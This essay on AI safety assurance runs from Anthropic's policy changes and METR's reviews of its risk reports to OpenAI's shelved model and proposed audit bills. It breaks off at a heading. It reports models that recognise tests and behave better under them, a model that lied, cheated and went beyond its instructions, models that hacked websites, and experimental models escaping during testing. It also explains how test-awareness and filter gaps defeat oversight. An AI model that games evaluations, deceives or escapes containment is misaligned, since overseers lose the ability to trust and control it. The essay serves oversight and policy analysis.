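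The ratio used earlier for test results can also illustrate the effect of such pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that unpressured assessors would clear 90% of models that are below the threshold and 20% of those above it. A clearance then multiplies the odds that a model is below the threshold by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the assessors start to clear every doubtful case, they might clear 98% of the models below the threshold and 60% of those above it. The ratio then falls to about 1.6, so an announced clearance is much weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, even though nobody has lied.

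Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can describe a risk more frankly when its conclusion does not trigger a penalty.

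Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic's actions, but sees flexibility as its fundamental design principle. Another critic had expected the commitments to weaken, and objected more to what looked like an attempt to avoid responsibility for the lack of regulation.

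Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the original idea had an escape clause in case less careful competitors pressed ahead. He concedes that people could easily have read the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He first pushed for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53, so he probably wasn't motivated mainly by fear of that law's fines.

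The critics have a good point about timing. A promise to pause is easy to make while the models are weak, and Anthropic withdrew it when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. Karnofsky replies that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. That may be true, and it supports changing the policy early, but it does not make the old promise any more reliable for those who had trusted it.

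Karnofsky fears that assessors will not report a bad result if it forces the company to stop, while his critics fear that the company will not act on a bad result unless something forces it to. The old policy was better at making the company act, and the new one may be better at getting bad results reported. Karnofsky's evidence comes from inside the company, where he was well placed to see the pressure, but he was also defending his own work. Only evidence from after the change could settle the matter, such as a risk report with an unwelcome conclusion and a record of what Anthropic did next.

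Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause if it thinks that is appropriate. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July.

Karnofsky accepts that the policy's text doesn't force a company to write a good risk report, and that another developer could copy the policy and publish perfunctory reports. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and embarrass those that write poor ones.

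## What checks of AI safety reports found, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can embarrass a company over a poor risk report, as Karnofsky expects, only if they can tell it is poor. Someone who has only the published text can judge little beyond its reasoning. METR, whose research tasks Google used to test Gemini, has been able to judge more because Anthropic has shown it unredacted reports and internal documents since 2025. METR has published its opinion of them.

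### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice, before its policy required one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. They were worried that a model might act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a flaw in important code or spoiling safety research.

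For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its behaviour tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked staff questions in writing and on calls, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

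METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. It mainly disputed the claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Anthropic had not specified which tasks counted as complex. It also thought a model might act on a bad motive without stating it in its written reasoning, though it considered this unlikely to matter in a model with such limited abilities. METR wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would have changed the conclusion.

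Anthropic revised the report before publishing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the final version lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. QinetiQ, by contrast, signed off the Nimrod work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

METR judged the redactions small, and fair because the missing details about training could have helped competitors. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised one withheld passage, which explained how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models.

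### A model that may recognise a test

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions (METR 2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic uses to look for bad goals and behaviour, because Opus 4.6 might detect that it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

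A good test can miss misbehaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks. Fifty realistic tests would have a 99.5% chance of catching it at least once. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of all the tests. The chance of catching it then falls to 22%, although the developer would still report 50 tests.

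METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is real evidence, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model. Similar reasoning reassured people about the Nimrod, although a popular AI model gets much more varied use in a month than a small fleet of aircraft does.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. The first covers the text METR originally received on 11 February, and the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers a revised text from 3 March. METR recommended the first review to readers. Both reviews are public, so readers can still see what METR found wrong before Anthropic made corrections.

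### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first that its new policy required. It covered the risk from automated research, which is that a model could do enough research by itself to speed up a technical field, above all AI, faster than people can manage. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for the time being, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such work.

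Anthropic would normally have supported this with tests of autonomy, but most of them had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. A low score would once have ruled out the dangerous ability to replace a researcher. But if a model with that ability would score 96% on a set of tasks, and a model that is only good at short, tidy assignments would score 95%, then a score of 95% is almost no evidence of which kind of model produced it.

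So Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* set out what was wrong with the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
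- The survey's title mentioned the threshold that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and did not do the same with the other 11.
- METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

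The follow-up messages could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that eight of 16 employees really think the chance is above 50% and eight think it is below. If two in each group misread the question, their mistakes cancel out and the survey still shows eight on each side. If the company then checks only the eight worrying answers, it corrects two of them and ends up with six against ten, which is further from the truth even though both corrections were right. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

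Anthropic wrote in the report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR in correspondence. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered directly.

METR also disputed the argument built on the survey. METR argued that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed without argument that AI research serves as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence.

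METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a whole field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report to rely on.

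METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and removed that issue from an updated review. The correction would make the summary accurate but the survey no more informative, much as Boston Scientific's 200 corrections to its test protocols left the software unchanged. METR's other suggestions would yield more information. It recommended adding an answer option for chances below 1%, using neutral wording, surveying more people, and tracking measures that might change earlier, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.

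This is only partly a case of paperwork displacing testing. Anthropic's tests had stopped working, so it had not dropped good tests to save effort, and it said in February that it hoped to develop new ones. Its system card also disclosed the five awkward answers. But the policy required a rating whether or not a good test existed, and Anthropic published a more confident rating than its survey could support.

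### Eleven months without the filters

In the February report, Anthropic also rated the risk of its models helping people make known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It listed the safeguards on its more capable models, including classifiers that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It said it manually vetted users exempt from these safeguards and tested the safeguards with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses.

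Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 corrected this account. The blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this safeguard, until April 2026.

About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic now says many of the vendors' screening was inadequate. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviewers had nothing to review.

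In the month the gap closed, an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had used models without authorisation. The Next Web does not report whether the tip also led the company to the missing classifiers. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened during the eleven months, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed.

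The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could be used for both good and harm.

This is fairly reassuring, because the hundreds of flagged exercises show that Sonnet 5 could recognise dangerous material. But reading flagged transcripts shows only how often the model raised a false alarm. To learn how often it missed dangerous material, staff would have needed to count the exercises it failed to flag or read a sample of the transcripts it passed. If it caught 80% of dangerous conversations and there was only one, it had a one in five chance of missing it.

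Anthropic changed its rating for February from very low to low. It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. METR could not have caught the mistake in its May review, which did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

The tests described in February could not have caught it either, because a bug bounty shows how well a classifier works when it is running, but not where it is running. In the factory table's terms, Anthropic had done the operational qualification and skipped the installation qualification. The Nimrod's assessors made a similar mistake when they recorded a fire suppression system in a bay that had none.

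A routine check would have taken little work. Each day, staff could have sent a harmless test message through every route to the models, with the classifier set to block it, and confirmed that the system blocked and logged it. They could also have compared the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifier had screened. The feedback platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day (133 million in eleven months), and the classifier's count for them would have been zero. Either check would probably have exposed the gap within days, but only if someone had included the feedback platforms.

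### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the August report, Anthropic also estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version as part of a much larger investigation of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

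METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

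The public sentence accurately gave Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's own later estimate as about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If the figure of 1.97 was about as uncertain, the true speed-up was almost as likely to be above two as below it. Readers of the public version would not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

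Anthropic had also reworded two thresholds since February. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help these people but do not meet the new threshold, so the models might well have met the old one.

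Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks substituting for experts is a reasonable scenario to put first, but worries about ignoring the others. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic at least announced the change, whereas xAI's final framework simply left out the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded.

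### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

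*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The company therefore gave up a commercially valuable model because of a test result, an effect that a document written only for show could not have had.

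The case doesn't settle how OpenAI would act if safety and profit clearly conflicted. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a strong model to sell. The case also came two months after OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, when another incident would have been especially damaging.

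Other tests had already slowed OpenAI down. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyberattack abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also treated uncertainty as a reason for caution in August, when it raised its rating for misalignment, the danger of models acting on bad motives, from very low to low. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to allow for uncertainty after recent incidents.

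OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It held back some larger runs until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for them, and restarted one on 28 August. An accident prompted these pauses, so they are weaker evidence that testing catches problems in advance. But OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally, which would catch some problems earlier.

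Anthropic also has an unreleased model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company plans to keep for internal use. Model 2 might be too dangerous to release or too specialised, or Anthropic might not want competitors to learn from it, so it would be a mistake to count it as a release that testing stopped.

The three questions first asked about the oven spreadsheet get quite different answers in these cases.

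| Case | Could it have produced a bad result? | Would a bad result have changed a decision? | Who was the record for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | Only if someone put the chance at 50% or more | Probably, since it was a main input on whether the model had crossed a threshold | The staff applying the policy, and then the public |
| Tests of the biological classifiers | Yes where they were running, no on the feedback platforms | Yes, Anthropic says it fixes the weaknesses it finds | Anthropic's safety staff, and readers of the risk report |
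| Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up | Yes, and it came very close | Hard to tell, as Anthropic had reworded the threshold | The public, with a franker version for METR |
| METR's spring reviews | Yes, and the May review did | Too late for the release of Opus 4.6, though Anthropic revised its texts | The public, though Anthropic could veto the May review |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, and they did | Yes, OpenAI cancelled the launch | OpenAI's own managers |

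The most consequential tests in the table have the least published detail. The Journal broke the story, and OpenAI then described the results in general terms. Nobody outside the company can tell how it measured deception or whether it set the passing threshold before seeing the scores.

### Candour and what it leaves out

Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first and now says he was wrong. The August report contained much alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to disclose them. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

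Anthropic's disclosure of 133 million unfiltered exchanges in its report is a good argument against the suspicion that the reports are pure paperwork. The presentation of the Nimrod safety case, by contrast, left out the open hazards. If, to use invented figures, a candid company admitted an embarrassing failure in 80% of its reports and a company writing only for appearances did so in 10%, an admission would multiply the odds that a company is candid by eight.

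But Mowshowitz adds the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A company that admitted its moderate failures and hid the serious ones might also publish an admission 80% of the time. The ratio would then be one, so readers couldn't use the admission to tell which kind of company had written it.

Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the August report's misalignment section for omissions and excessive redaction. The model took 24 minutes. Its review, which Anthropic published, described the section as candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

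The review also noted that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how well its models behave, and argued that it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An Anthropic model is hardly an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged, but the company did publish this criticism of its own redactions.

Even a candid company can disclose only what it has noticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI. He therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model.

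Outside reviewers can narrow the gap, but their access varies widely. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It ran only a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

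For the November investigation, METR got far more information, including figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

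There is a serious reason for the redactions, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same. METR listed important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that something is missing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the investigation, and thinks Congress should subpoena the withheld material. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, so outsiders who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

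In October 2025 METR found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. A year later it was studying a more sensitive subject, so the two cases are not directly comparable. But by August 2026 Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements in its models. The company now has to judge them partly from internal figures on the pace of its research, which it has good commercial reasons to keep secret. This suggests that redactions will become a bigger problem.

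## Proposals for keeping AI assurance tied to testing

METR could investigate Anthropic only because the company allowed it to. Engineers, researchers and legislators have proposed ways to make AI assurance depend less on a developer's goodwill. But a developer can often meet a new requirement by writing a document instead of running a better test, so each proposal should be checked to see what it would make people do.

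### Safety cases for AI

Interest in safety cases for AI grew in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described how a developer could argue that a model is safe to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explored what such a case might look like. Both papers justified the idea by citing industries that already use safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since referred to safety cases in their frameworks.

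In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at York, argued that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In most AI safety cases, a developer finishes a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They warn that a safety case written only to justify release could become paper safety.

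The timing matters because some precautions are easy to take only early on. A developer that worries about biological weapons before training a model can filter some of the relevant material out of the training data. If it discovers the problem after training, it may have to retrain the model or rely on filters around it, and it will have a strong reason to argue that the filters are enough. Tim Kelly predicted the same of engineers who start a safety case after the design is final.

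Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of some of these arguments. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. If a model fails a set of hacking exercises, somebody still has to explain why it would also fail against a real network.

### Two hazards, followed through a model's life

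Under the method Feakins and colleagues prefer, a developer first lists hazards and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It removes the hazards it can, reduces the others, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It tracks all this in a hazard log and repeats the work as the system changes. The safety case then explains the results.

They demonstrate the method on two hazards. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The other is a model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

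The proposal sets out its argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which many British military aircraft programmes use. The top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. Below it are goals for controlling each hazard during development, during deployment and after deployment. Each of these needs evidence, which must be a reference to data or results rather than another claim. The notation has symbols to mark goals and evidence that still have to be filled in, so gaps are easy to see.

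For the weapons hazard, the analysis behind the diagram might run as follows:

1. The model can help with weapons because its training data contain relevant material. There is too much data for the developer to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer, to discourage harmful ones. This works imperfectly, so more protection is needed.
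3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. The "risk owner", whoever is responsible for the hazard, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner also has to consider side effects, because training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

The risk owner needs a standard for that last decision. Engineers often combine the probability of an accident with its severity, but if the accident could cause human extinction, the severity seems infinite and even a tiny probability looks intolerable. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the owner keeps reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To apply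 it honestly, the owner needs to know how much each measure helps, which requires testing.

The method would probably get developers to run some tests that they now run too late or not at all. When they test during training, they can still change the training in response, and a hazard log shows which problems remain unsolved. But the method would not force anyone to act on the log, just as the Nimrod's list of open hazards did not.

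The worked case also shows how paperwork could displace testing again. Its evidence comes from published research on AI safety, not from tests of a particular model. That is fine for an illustration, but a developer that filled in its own diagram this way would show only that a method had worked elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry has no established standards for deriving safety requirements. Until such standards exist, developers have to set their own pass mark for each goal.

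Researchers who concentrate on release decisions can reasonably defend that focus. Engineers choose the parts of an engine, but a model acquires many of its abilities in training without anyone having designed them, so the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Feakins and colleagues agree that the existing research contains rigorous tests, and that many quantitative methods from engineering may not work on such systems. There is also little evidence that starting a safety case early prevents accidents, as a 2020 review that Habli co-wrote showed. A developer could combine the two approaches by analysing hazards before training and still testing hard before release.

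### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wants developers to collect evidence and report the risks they find rather than aim to produce safety cases. He argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", because people who set out to argue that a model is safe become worse judges of whether it is. Nancy Leveson made much the same complaint about safety cases in older industries.

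Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really objecting to cases that begin with their conclusion. This is only a partial answer, because even an author who starts early is supposed to end up with a claim that the system is safe, and will usually have a release date in mind.

Clymer and colleagues suggested another remedy, in which reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave had proposed the risk case as a replacement for the safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues would keep both. Two opposing documents would be more useful than a renamed safety case, because somebody would have the job of finding faults. Whoever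 writes the risk case would need access to the model, since otherwise they could only reinterpret the developer's file.

Greenblatt's preference for evidence over argument also has a problem, since people still have to reason about evidence to draw conclusions from it. Supporters of safety cases add that writing out the reasoning can reveal dangers that no test has shown. Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but if the public has 100 million conversations with the model each day, about 100 of them will turn hostile. A developer that only collected test results might never think of this, whereas one that had to argue that hostile behaviour was under control would have to address rare cases.

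Anthropic's risk reports are fairly close to what Greenblatt wants, but their record is mixed. The company used them to disclose the gap in its biological filters, but also to publish a rating that rested largely on its staff survey, which was a weak test.

Greenblatt worries that some researchers are building tests that would support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad. Developers could address this problem in both safety cases and risk reports by stating before each test what result would delay or stop a release. He also doubts that companies will make convincing safety cases for extremely powerful models in the next few years. If he is right, a law requiring such cases would either stop development or, more likely, lead regulators to accept unconvincing ones.

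### Auditors by the end of December

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In December they agreed to deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

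- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

A company could meet all of these deadlines without testing a model. It needs to make appointments, publish a timetable, write standards and try to hold a meeting. It also has to hire the auditor a month before its standards are due, so the first auditors may start with no standards to audit against. Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The accord's definition of the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor is also incomplete, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

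The deadlines could still be useful. A company has to hire people before they can test anything, and a good auditor with wide access could find a lot even without an agreed standard. But the accord leaves the quality of the audit to the company and the auditor it picks.

### The bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed three stronger schemes, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

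The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

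The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. Along with these tests, the bill would mandate safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

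Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. They would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

| Proposal | Who would test | What could follow a bad result |
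|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor hired by each company | Nothing binding |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
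| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer could not release the model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block the model's release |

Of the four bills, Anthropic's draft does the least to ensure that a bad test result would change a decision. Under it, the government would have no power to act if an evaluator found a serious danger that was not imminent. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen shows what the model could do, but seldom that someone is about to do it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

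*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the state's proposed Assure Act would also extend its AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. The auditors would address one weakness of SB 53, which does not require an independent audit.

### Who pays, and who gets in

Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would rule out a bonus for a pass, but an evaluator could still lose future work by writing a critical report. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, it costs the evaluator an average of $5 million in fees. A regulator could remove much of the pressure to please the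 developer by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee from the developer.

Government evaluators would have no client to lose. They would also have an easier job than the FDA, which cannot test every device. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and testing a model leaves it intact, so a government could realistically test all of these models.

A resident evaluator could also check directly, from inside the company, that the filters were running on every route to a model. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. But an evaluator who saw only what the company's staff chose to show could have missed the feedback platforms, as the staff themselves did.

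Testing before internal use is sensible because a model can do harm before its public release. But it would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's experimental models escaped while the company was testing them. Evaluators would also have to check that the test environment could contain the model.

The largest practical problem is finding people who can do the work. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. If the law requires audits before there are enough competent auditors, companies will probably get the easiest kind to supply, in which an auditor checks that a framework exists and that staff signed the right forms. Haddon-Cave and Lord Cullen both criticised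 auditors for working this way.

Delay is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months, the rate assumed earlier to illustrate safety margins, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The bill would also let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, limit how fast a developer's models improve. To enforce the limit, CAISI would need a test that can still measure improvement, and Anthropic's clearest tests can no longer do this.

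### What AI regulators could take from the FDA

The FDA faced a similar problem of too much paperwork and uninformative tests, and its guidance on Computer Software Assurance contains at least three ideas that could work for AI.

The guidance scales effort to the harm each function could cause. AI developers already do this to some extent when they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but their system cards still run to hundreds of pages. A regulator could accept a paragraph on a minor risk and ask for much more detail on tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. The original FRONTIER Act would have scaled duties to the developer's size, which is easier to measure than potential harm but a poorer guide to it if a small company builds a very capable model.

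The FDA also asks firms to record the faults they find and what they did about them. For each serious fault, a system card could list the test that exposed it, the change the developer made and the result of the repeat test. Readers would then learn which tests can find faults. A long list of faults should not by itself count against a developer, because developers would then list fewer faults.

A developer could also plant faults by training 20 copies of a model to misbehave in various ways, mixing them with normal copies, and counting how many its testers identify. If they catch 18, a faulty copy has a 10% chance of passing, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is free of such faults by up to ten. If they catch only four, a pass multiplies the odds by at most 1.25. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the tenfold figure could be too high, but a low score would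 still be strong evidence that the testing is weak.

Finally, the FDA counts unscripted testing as proper evidence. This suits AI because people who attack a model often find faults by following up a strange answer that nobody could have planned for. A regulator that gave credit only for standard benchmarks would push developers towards tests that may already be too easy for their models. The FDA's advice to set pass and fail criteria before exploratory testing would help with AI too. However, the FDA asks for only a summary of successful tests, which would not help, and AI developers have little excuse for recording so little, since they can save every conversation automatically.

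### Where factory software is different

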